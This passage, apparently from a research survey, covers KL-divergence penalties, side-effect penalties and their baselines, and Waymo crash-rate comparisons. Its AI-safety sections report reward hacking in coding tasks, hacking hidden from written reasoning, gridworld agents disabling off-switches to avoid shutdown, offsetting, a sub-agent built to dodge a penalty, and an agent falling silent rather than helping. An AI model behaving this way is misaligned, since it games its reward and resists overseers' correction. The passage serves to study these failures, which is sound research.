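*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a serious problem when the reference is an imitation of people. Suppose that people never sabotage a task, but a model trained to imitate them does so 1% of the time because it can't rule sabotage out. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01, which is good by the usual measure. A further trained model that also sabotages 1% of tasks can have zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence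 from the people is infinite because they never sabotage.

More training data may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that gives some probability to every possible explanation of human behaviour and favours simple ones. In an unprecedented situation, it has to give some probability to simple behaviour that people would never show. A reward-seeking agent can wait for such a situation and then switch to that behaviour permanently, incurring the penalty roughly once. The size of that penalty depends on how simple the agent's goal and the unprecedented event are, and it grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

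Because real models imitate imperfectly, Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies, and capped its total divergence from the original Mixtral over each conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used up much of its allowance in the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. With a cap of 10, it still often fell silent, and GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model imitating them. However, a silent teacher is far from a disaster, and the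 experiment did not confirm the theory's claim that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple.

The proposed solution is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people would give it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. With high probability, a policy that is close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

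Later experiments on the penalty have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on coding tasks with exploitable flaws, using no penalty and two penalty strengths. The prompts described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them at most of the settings. This is not a direct test of Cohen's theory, because the prompts revealed the hacks, but it shows that a penalty may fail to prevent hacking. In follow-up work at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the penalty also made models' written reasoning reflect their hacking less faithfully.

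On the other hand, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a penalty for moving away from the original model substantially reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. But the penalty also led to poor learning on an arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that this trade-off arises because the penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

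Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, calls the penalty unnecessary for long reasoning because the model may move far from its starting point anyway. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it on such tasks. They warn, however, that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or another language model.

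## Side-effect penalties: compared with the past, with inaction, or with the next moment

A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how far training can change a language model's behaviour. Impact regularization limits how far an agent can change its surroundings. It addresses the problem that a designer can describe a task but can't list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. An agent that earns reward only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path, because nothing in its reward gives the vase any value. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

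total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures the distance between two states of the world, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. The formula discourages change without forbidding it. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still make one if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

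*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline state from the choice of distance measure, because each can cause different problems.

### Measuring the distance

A simple measure of distance from the baseline is how hard it would be to return to it. But once returning is impossible, this measure is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

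Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. For every state s that the world could be in, the agent works out how easily it could get there from the baseline state and from the current state. Reachability R is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a number at or just below 1. It is zero if s is out of reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d = average over all s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

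Suppose there are ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. If breaking a vase makes five of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.5. If also breaking a window rules out two more, the penalty rises to 0.7. With γ at 0.99, delays also add slightly to the penalty. For example, a state that now takes three steps to reach instead of two loses about 0.01 of reachability.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) looks at goals rather than states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ, the most reward it could collect for that goal from now on, first if it takes the action it is considering and then if it does nothing for one step. The penalty for the action is

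Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

If two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 after the agent does nothing, and 7 and 8 after it acts, the penalty is (3 + 2)/16, or about 0.31. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used, this subtracts about 0.21 from the task reward. The auxiliary goals don't have to be related to what the designer cares about. In one test environment, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect, presumably because damage such as a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals at once.

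AUP counts both gains and losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because a measure that counts only losses would not penalize an agent for preventing its own shutdown. An agent that stops people from switching it off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, so there is no loss to count.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world changes by itself, and under this baseline even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. Once the dish is eaten, no state that contains it can be reached, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. They call this *interference*.

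The *inaction baseline* avoids this by using the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized 1 for every later step in which the vase is intact. Over 18 steps it loses 18 and ends up with 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, it is penalized for only 4 steps and ends up with 46. The agent therefore puts the vase back and lets it break, which is called *offsetting*.

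Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step. The agent is penalized only once for removing the vase, at the step when it removes it. One step later, the vase is already off the belt and would stay off if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

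In its simplest form, though, this baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent predicts what would happen if it took its latest action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it skipped that action too, then compares the two futures.

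Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Without rollouts, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is at most 1, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable it at the next. If the comparison is with being shut down, the penalty for the same action is 250 at the discount rate they used.

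### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and distance measure in gridworlds, which are simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

| Test | Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the dish on the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
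| Vase | Take the vase off the belt and leave it off | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Push a box aside, not into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The attainable-utility measure had nearly the same results, although one version sometimes avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline. The simple measure, which is how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed the box test with all three baselines. Pushing the box either way is irreversible, so a box moved aside gets the same penalty as a box stuck in a corner. The simple measure passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant.

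On the sushi and vase tests, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the misbehaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. The agents with a penalty that failed those tests scored 0, so a penalty with the wrong baseline made a mostly harmless agent misbehave consistently.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own five tests. AUP with stepwise inaction and rollouts passed all five. AUP with the starting state as its baseline stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person and disabled its off-switch. AUP with inaction from the start as its baseline failed only the vase test. A version that counted only losses disabled its off-switch. The agent without a penalty pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch, but left the pallet alone and kept the vase safe.

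These experiments show that a baseline can cause a particular kind of misbehaviour, but they don't show that stepwise inaction is safe in general. The researchers designed each environment to expose one known fault, and most of the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a delayed harm that stepwise inaction fails to prevent even with rollouts. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent is penalized. A step later, the door is already open, so doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, and the agent receives no further penalty for walking away.

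Suppose the broken vase costs 10 and closing the door costs 1 in lost time. Ignoring any other effects, the totals are:

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 10 | 11 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 | 1 |

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for all offsetting, good or bad, while inaction from the start preserves it. To penalize delayed harm properly, a designer needs an agent that will close the door but won't put the saved vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the point of the task, while opening the door was only a means to an end.

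In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start and using the task reward to make the distinction. The designer rewards the agent in every state where the vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so the agent would lose reward by putting it back. They argue that this is a fair demand on designers, who have to specify the task anyway.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent after it completes the task. States in which the task is complete may have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore them. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work also has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the task instead. The agent would not be allowed to undo the effects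 of reaching the goal, such as a vase remaining intact, but could undo everything else. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a definite goal.

A compromise is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for saving the vase, the baseline includes the saved vase, but a door the agent opened without reward still counts as a deviation. This works only if rewards mark real achievements. If the designer also gave a small reward for opening the door, the open door would become part of the baseline.

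### When doing nothing is a disaster

If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The 2018 paper points out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. AUP also has the opposite problem. Staying on the road changes the future enormously compared with crashing, so ordinary steering can count as a large impact.

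Starting the inaction baseline from an earlier moment may not help. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving in the starting state, so inaction from the start also ends in a crash. Rollouts have a similar problem when they assume that the agent does nothing after its next action. An agent considering a jump would have to assume that it can't prepare to land.

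Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, perhaps one that experts write for the task, like the trusted policies used in conservative bandits. Krakovna and colleagues disagree. In their 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not that is good, so that the penalty excludes outcomes the agent did not cause. Standing still is both safe and the default for a cleaning robot, but for a moving car the default of doing nothing is unsafe. A safe policy such as "follow the road" also requires knowledge of the task, which general side-effect penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

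*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes another loophole in the stepwise baseline. An agent could build a second agent to do its work and then do nothing itself, so that it never departs from the baseline. Rollouts would penalize building the second agent in some cases.

### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper also argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task. Each task is to reach some state of the world, and its value is γᴺ if the agent would need N steps.

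Without a baseline, this reward leads to interference. Suppose someone will eat some food unless the agent takes it away. While the food is uneaten, the agent could carry out both tasks that need it uneaten and tasks that need it eaten. Once it is eaten, only the second kind is possible. By the formula in the paper, the agent prefers to take the food unless tasks of the second kind are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first, which is 100 times as likely when γ is 0.99.

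To prevent this, the agent imagines a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both attempt the future task, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have finished. If the reference agent needs four steps and γ is 0.9, the task is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, whether the real agent needs two steps or four. If side effects make the real agent need six, the value falls to 0.53. If the reference agent could never finish, because the person would have eaten the food, the real agent gains nothing by taking the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, following the baseline policy is optimal for an agent with no other task.

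They tested the method in gridworlds, including two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table shows the average number of bad events per episode. The future-task agents used a neural network to estimate the values.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
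| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Adding the baseline almost eliminated interference but did not change the side effects, presumably because nothing in the other four environments moves unless the agent moves it. When it used exact values instead of estimates, the method with a baseline had no bad events in the four environments small enough to compute those values.

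Random events complicate the comparison. Suppose that 10% of the time, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen, but it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases. A baseline that averages over all cases has a vase that is one-tenth broken, which matches neither outcome. The agent would need to know which case it is in. A simulation can be rerun with the same random numbers to find this out, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do the same in the real world.

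### Chaos, good changes and the weight of the penalty

Lindner and colleagues discuss a related problem in environments where small actions have large consequences. If an agent's ordinary movements eventually change the weather, the world will differ greatly from any baseline in which the agent stayed still. A high penalty weight λ then stops the agent from doing anything, while a low one lets it cause real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it foresees more of these differences. One possible solution is to compare probabilities rather than single histories, since moving around may change tomorrow's weather without making a storm any more likely.

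The measures described so far also do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In an example from the same paper, an AI system runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is shut. If one reaction releases 1 kg of poison and another releases 3 kg of oxygen, the system will choose the poison. Changing λ can't fix this, because it scales both penalties equally. The designer would have to list which changes matter, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

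Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of values that make an agent both useful and safe may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in steps could go straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

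### Harm compared with a default action

Researchers who define harm with causal models must also choose a baseline, which they call the default. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the common philosophical view that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. It measures harm as the expected loss compared with the result of a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better.

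Their first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 therefore harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

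This result depends on the default. If treatment 2 were already standard practice, a doctor who gave treatment 1 instead would lose some patients whom treatment 2 would have cured. If the two treatments succeed or fail independently, these patients are 80% of the 20% who die under treatment 1, or 16% of all patients. Treatment 1, which harmed nobody under the earlier default, now counts as harmful, even though it saves an equal number of patients who would have died under treatment 2. Richens and colleagues accept that the right default varies. It might be a placebo for a drug, or normal clinical practice for a negligent decision.

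A default also separates the harm an agent causes from bad luck. In another example, an AI system manages an investment on which Alice expects to make $100, though the return is very uncertain. The system can multiply her stake, add a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. A risk-averse system never chooses the extra $10, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. A system that avoids harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return, because the market's ups and downs would have happened anyway.

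Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The harm figure depends on the model's estimate of how each patient would have done without the drug, which researchers can't observe directly in any trial.

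*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being rather than a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level. In one example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob. Steering into the fence helped him compared with doing nothing, which would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob compares it with what he thinks he would have done if the car had alerted him, and says it harmed him.

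In another example, a hospital uses software that is better overall than doctors at finding brain tumours. The software misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital compares it with other outcomes possible under its policy of using the software, which it considers the best policy available. Both sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength that their definition traces such disputes to the choice of default. This clarifies the dispute, but a court would still have to decide which default to use.

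Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute when the possible actions form a continuous range, as with the drug dose.

### Tests on language-model agents

Language-model agents that can run commands on a computer have made side effects a practical concern. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Such damage is harder to notice because the user sees that the task is done. If only the agent changes the files during a test, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same, so comparing the files before and after is enough. On a shared server where colleagues also delete files, that comparison would attribute their deletions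 to the agent.

Most recent safeguards for these agents avoid choosing a baseline by using rules. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a separate penalty for breaking explicit rules, such as reading a file before changing it. On one benchmark, harmful actions fell about sixfold with no significant change in task success, although the small model tested rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes other measures, including software that blocks actions that are hard to reverse and labels that mark a tool as "destructive", which agents can ignore. Such rules cover only the harms that someone anticipated. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies an easily overlooked harm, in which reading something can permanently remove an option that the agent needs later. Other recent tests treat an unnecessary read as a wasted step at worst.

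Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty modelled on AUP. Several weaker overseer models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a baseline action. The system also adjusts λ after each step. With a target of one violation in ten steps, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles when violations occur at the target rate.

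They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Method | Violations | Average reward |
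|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about 40% with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. But the 0% in the first row is true by definition, because Overman and Bayati counted only violations beyond those of the least bad action available. A player who had to choose between two betrayals would be counted as having no violations after choosing the lesser one. Their mathematical guarantee likewise assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, and they acknowledge that finding such an action can be difficult.

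## Crash statistics: which crashes are counted

Researchers who test side-effect penalties can simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can rerun a year of city traffic with people driving the robotaxis. To judge whether a driverless fleet is safer than people, researchers instead compare its crash rate with a human benchmark, which is a crash rate for human drivers, adjusted to be comparable with the fleet's. Both rates have the same form:

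crash rate = crashes / miles driven

US companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats crash reports alone as surveillance, not as an evaluation of safety. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't, so nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Most of the evidence is therefore about Waymo.

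A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that goes 100 miles and hits someone else's car has also crashed once in 100 miles, because the fleet's mileage excludes the other car's. It has the same record as each of the two drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with their combined rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo's safety page puts the 2022 national rate at 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The rates in the rest of this section count vehicles.

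### What companies report and what people report

Since July 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report nearly any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

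Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. In many states they need to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and some don't report it even then, for instance to avoid a higher insurance premium. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. The property-damage figure is quite uncertain. Waymo's page gives it as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study both times.

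NHTSA brought the two systems closer together in June 2025. A company no longer has to report that another vehicle hit its car if the damage was below $1,000 and nothing more serious happened, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies must still report any crash that kills someone, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or leads to a tow or a trip to hospital. According to a notice in the Federal Register, two companies also no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. In most of these incidents another vehicle hits the company's car, so a fleet's reported total should fall after June 2025 even if its driving stays the same. Anyone using a company's own past record as the baseline has to allow for this drop.

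### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made driverless and human crashes comparable by discarding driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. They started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads, that weren't crashes, or in which a person was driving, and two more that lacked information, which left 736.

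The three researchers then read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if the only evidence was that someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without such agreement. They judged 80 incidents reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. To be cautious, they included the possibly reportable incidents, for a total of 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

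The human baseline uses police records from Arizona, California and Texas for the same urban areas and years, along with federal mileage estimates. It excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, while Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
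|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's overall crash rate is 60% to 75% below the human rate. The estimates for individual cities are less certain. By a standard calculation for rare events, the two crashes in Austin are compatible with a rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, and the interval for San Francisco is 4% to 58% below the human rate. Part of the gap in Phoenix may come from Arizona's $300 reporting threshold, which adds minor crashes to the human record. The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead of human mileage gives a benchmark of 3.84 and a difference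 of 67%.

Waymo's cars had 14 crashes that injured someone. Their rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the 1.49 for human drivers, with an interval from 68% to 89%. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often, though the interval just includes no difference. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

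The main weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, relying on accounts that companies write and partly redact. They classed 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes as "maybe" cases. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 0.50, 88% below the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate if it had 203 crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of its 308 other contacts.

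The researchers probably discarded some contacts that belonged in the total. They checked whether the reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But by those percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If 16% of Waymo's discarded contacts belonged in the total, its rate would be 2.26, still 44% below the human rate. This adjustment probably overstates the error, because police may attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if a person had been driving.

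David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The study warns that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't make a driverless fleet "safe", since the human record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving. It adds that the result may not hold for other companies or for cities that Waymo enters later.

### How the filter decides the result

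Teoh and colleagues do not give a crash rate for all of Waymo's contacts, but one can be calculated from their tables. After exclusions such as those for private roads, but before the judgement about police reports, driverless Waymo cars had 372 contacts in 49.957 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
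|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 contacts | Police-reported | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| 64 police-reportable crashes | Police-reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| All 372 contacts | Police-reported, doubled to include unreported crashes | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8% lower |

Every row covers the same cars, miles and collisions. The first row is unfair to Waymo because it counts all of Waymo's scrapes but only the more serious human crashes. The second removes the scrapes from Waymo's count. The third keeps them and adds unreported crashes to the human count, using IIHS's statement that people leave around half of all crashes unreported. The 8% difference in that row could easily be due to chance, so the two rates are roughly level. But the study's estimate of the unreported share is over half, so the human rate of 8.1 is a minimum. If 60% of crashes went unreported, the human rate would be about 10.2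 and Waymo's would be 27% lower. Even that human rate may leave out contacts as slight as many of Waymo's, since a driver who brushes another bumper may not think of it as a crash.

The comparison in the first row appears in a 2024 preprint by M. Cummings. According to Kusano and colleagues, the preprint compared all of Waymo's reported contacts in California with a national rate of police-reported crashes and concluded that Waymo crashed about four times as often as people. They reproduce the result by dividing Waymo's 16.5 contacts per million miles in San Francisco by the national police-reported rate of 4.1. Kusano and colleagues all work for Waymo, but their objection to comparing all contacts with only police-reported crashes is sound.

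### Waymo's own method

Kusano and colleagues looked for a human crash rate that includes minor contacts, to compare with Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. They used police records, scaled up to allow for unreported crashes, and studies of ordinary cars fitted with cameras and sensors to record everything the cars hit.

| Human benchmark | Place | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
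|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted police records | Phoenix | 9.4 | 6.2 | 35% lower |
| Adjusted police records | San Francisco | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher* |
| Adjusted police records | All three cities | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9% lower* |
| Recorded private cars | All three cities (human data from several US areas) | 20.2 | 10.2 | 49% lower |
| Recorded cars, mostly ride-hail | San Francisco | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |

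*Not statistically significant.

In San Francisco, the human crash rate is six times as high in the recording studies as in adjusted police records, so Waymo looks much better than human drivers against the first and worse against the second. The recording studies include harmless events such as bumping a kerb, which inflates the human rate. Adjusted police records may understate it, because California records unusually few crashes without injuries. Waymo's own rate also depends heavily on which contacts are counted. Leaving out those that changed speeds by less than 1 mph moves its San Francisco rate from 57% above the adjusted police benchmark to 24% below it. Kusano and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether Waymo has more or fewer minor contacts than human drivers.

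The study gives more weight to injury crashes, which people report more consistently. To account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, it divides the human rate by about 0.68, which raises it from 1.92 to 2.80 per million miles. Waymo had three such crashes, or 0.41 per million miles, which is 78% below the unadjusted human rate and 85% below the adjusted one.

Most of the same team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They added crashes that set off an airbag and crashes with a suspected serious injury, and found that Waymo's rates were significantly lower for both. The largest difference was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% below the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more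 common for Waymo.

Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Only the first human rate is adjusted for unreported crashes. Airbag deployment is a useful outcome to count because the sensors respond to the force of the impact, so nobody has to judge whether a bruise counts as an injury. People still fail to report some airbag crashes, so the second row, if anything, understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo publishes the report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check the selection, but they have to trust the mileage figures.

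Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as IIHS's 81%, but the underlying rates are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, and IIHS uses 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably comes from the choice of roads, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's count of its own injury crashes is also higher, partly because it includes any alleged injury. Because Waymo's figures are higher for both human drivers and its own cars, the overall percentages are similar, but for San Francisco alone they are 90% and 76%.

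### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Researchers can include companies that keep their mileage private if they compare the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort companies' accounts of 2,450 incidents by type. To compare these with human drivers' crashes, Jang used the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported crashes was available. The comparison focused on incidents in which the vehicle had no driver on board.

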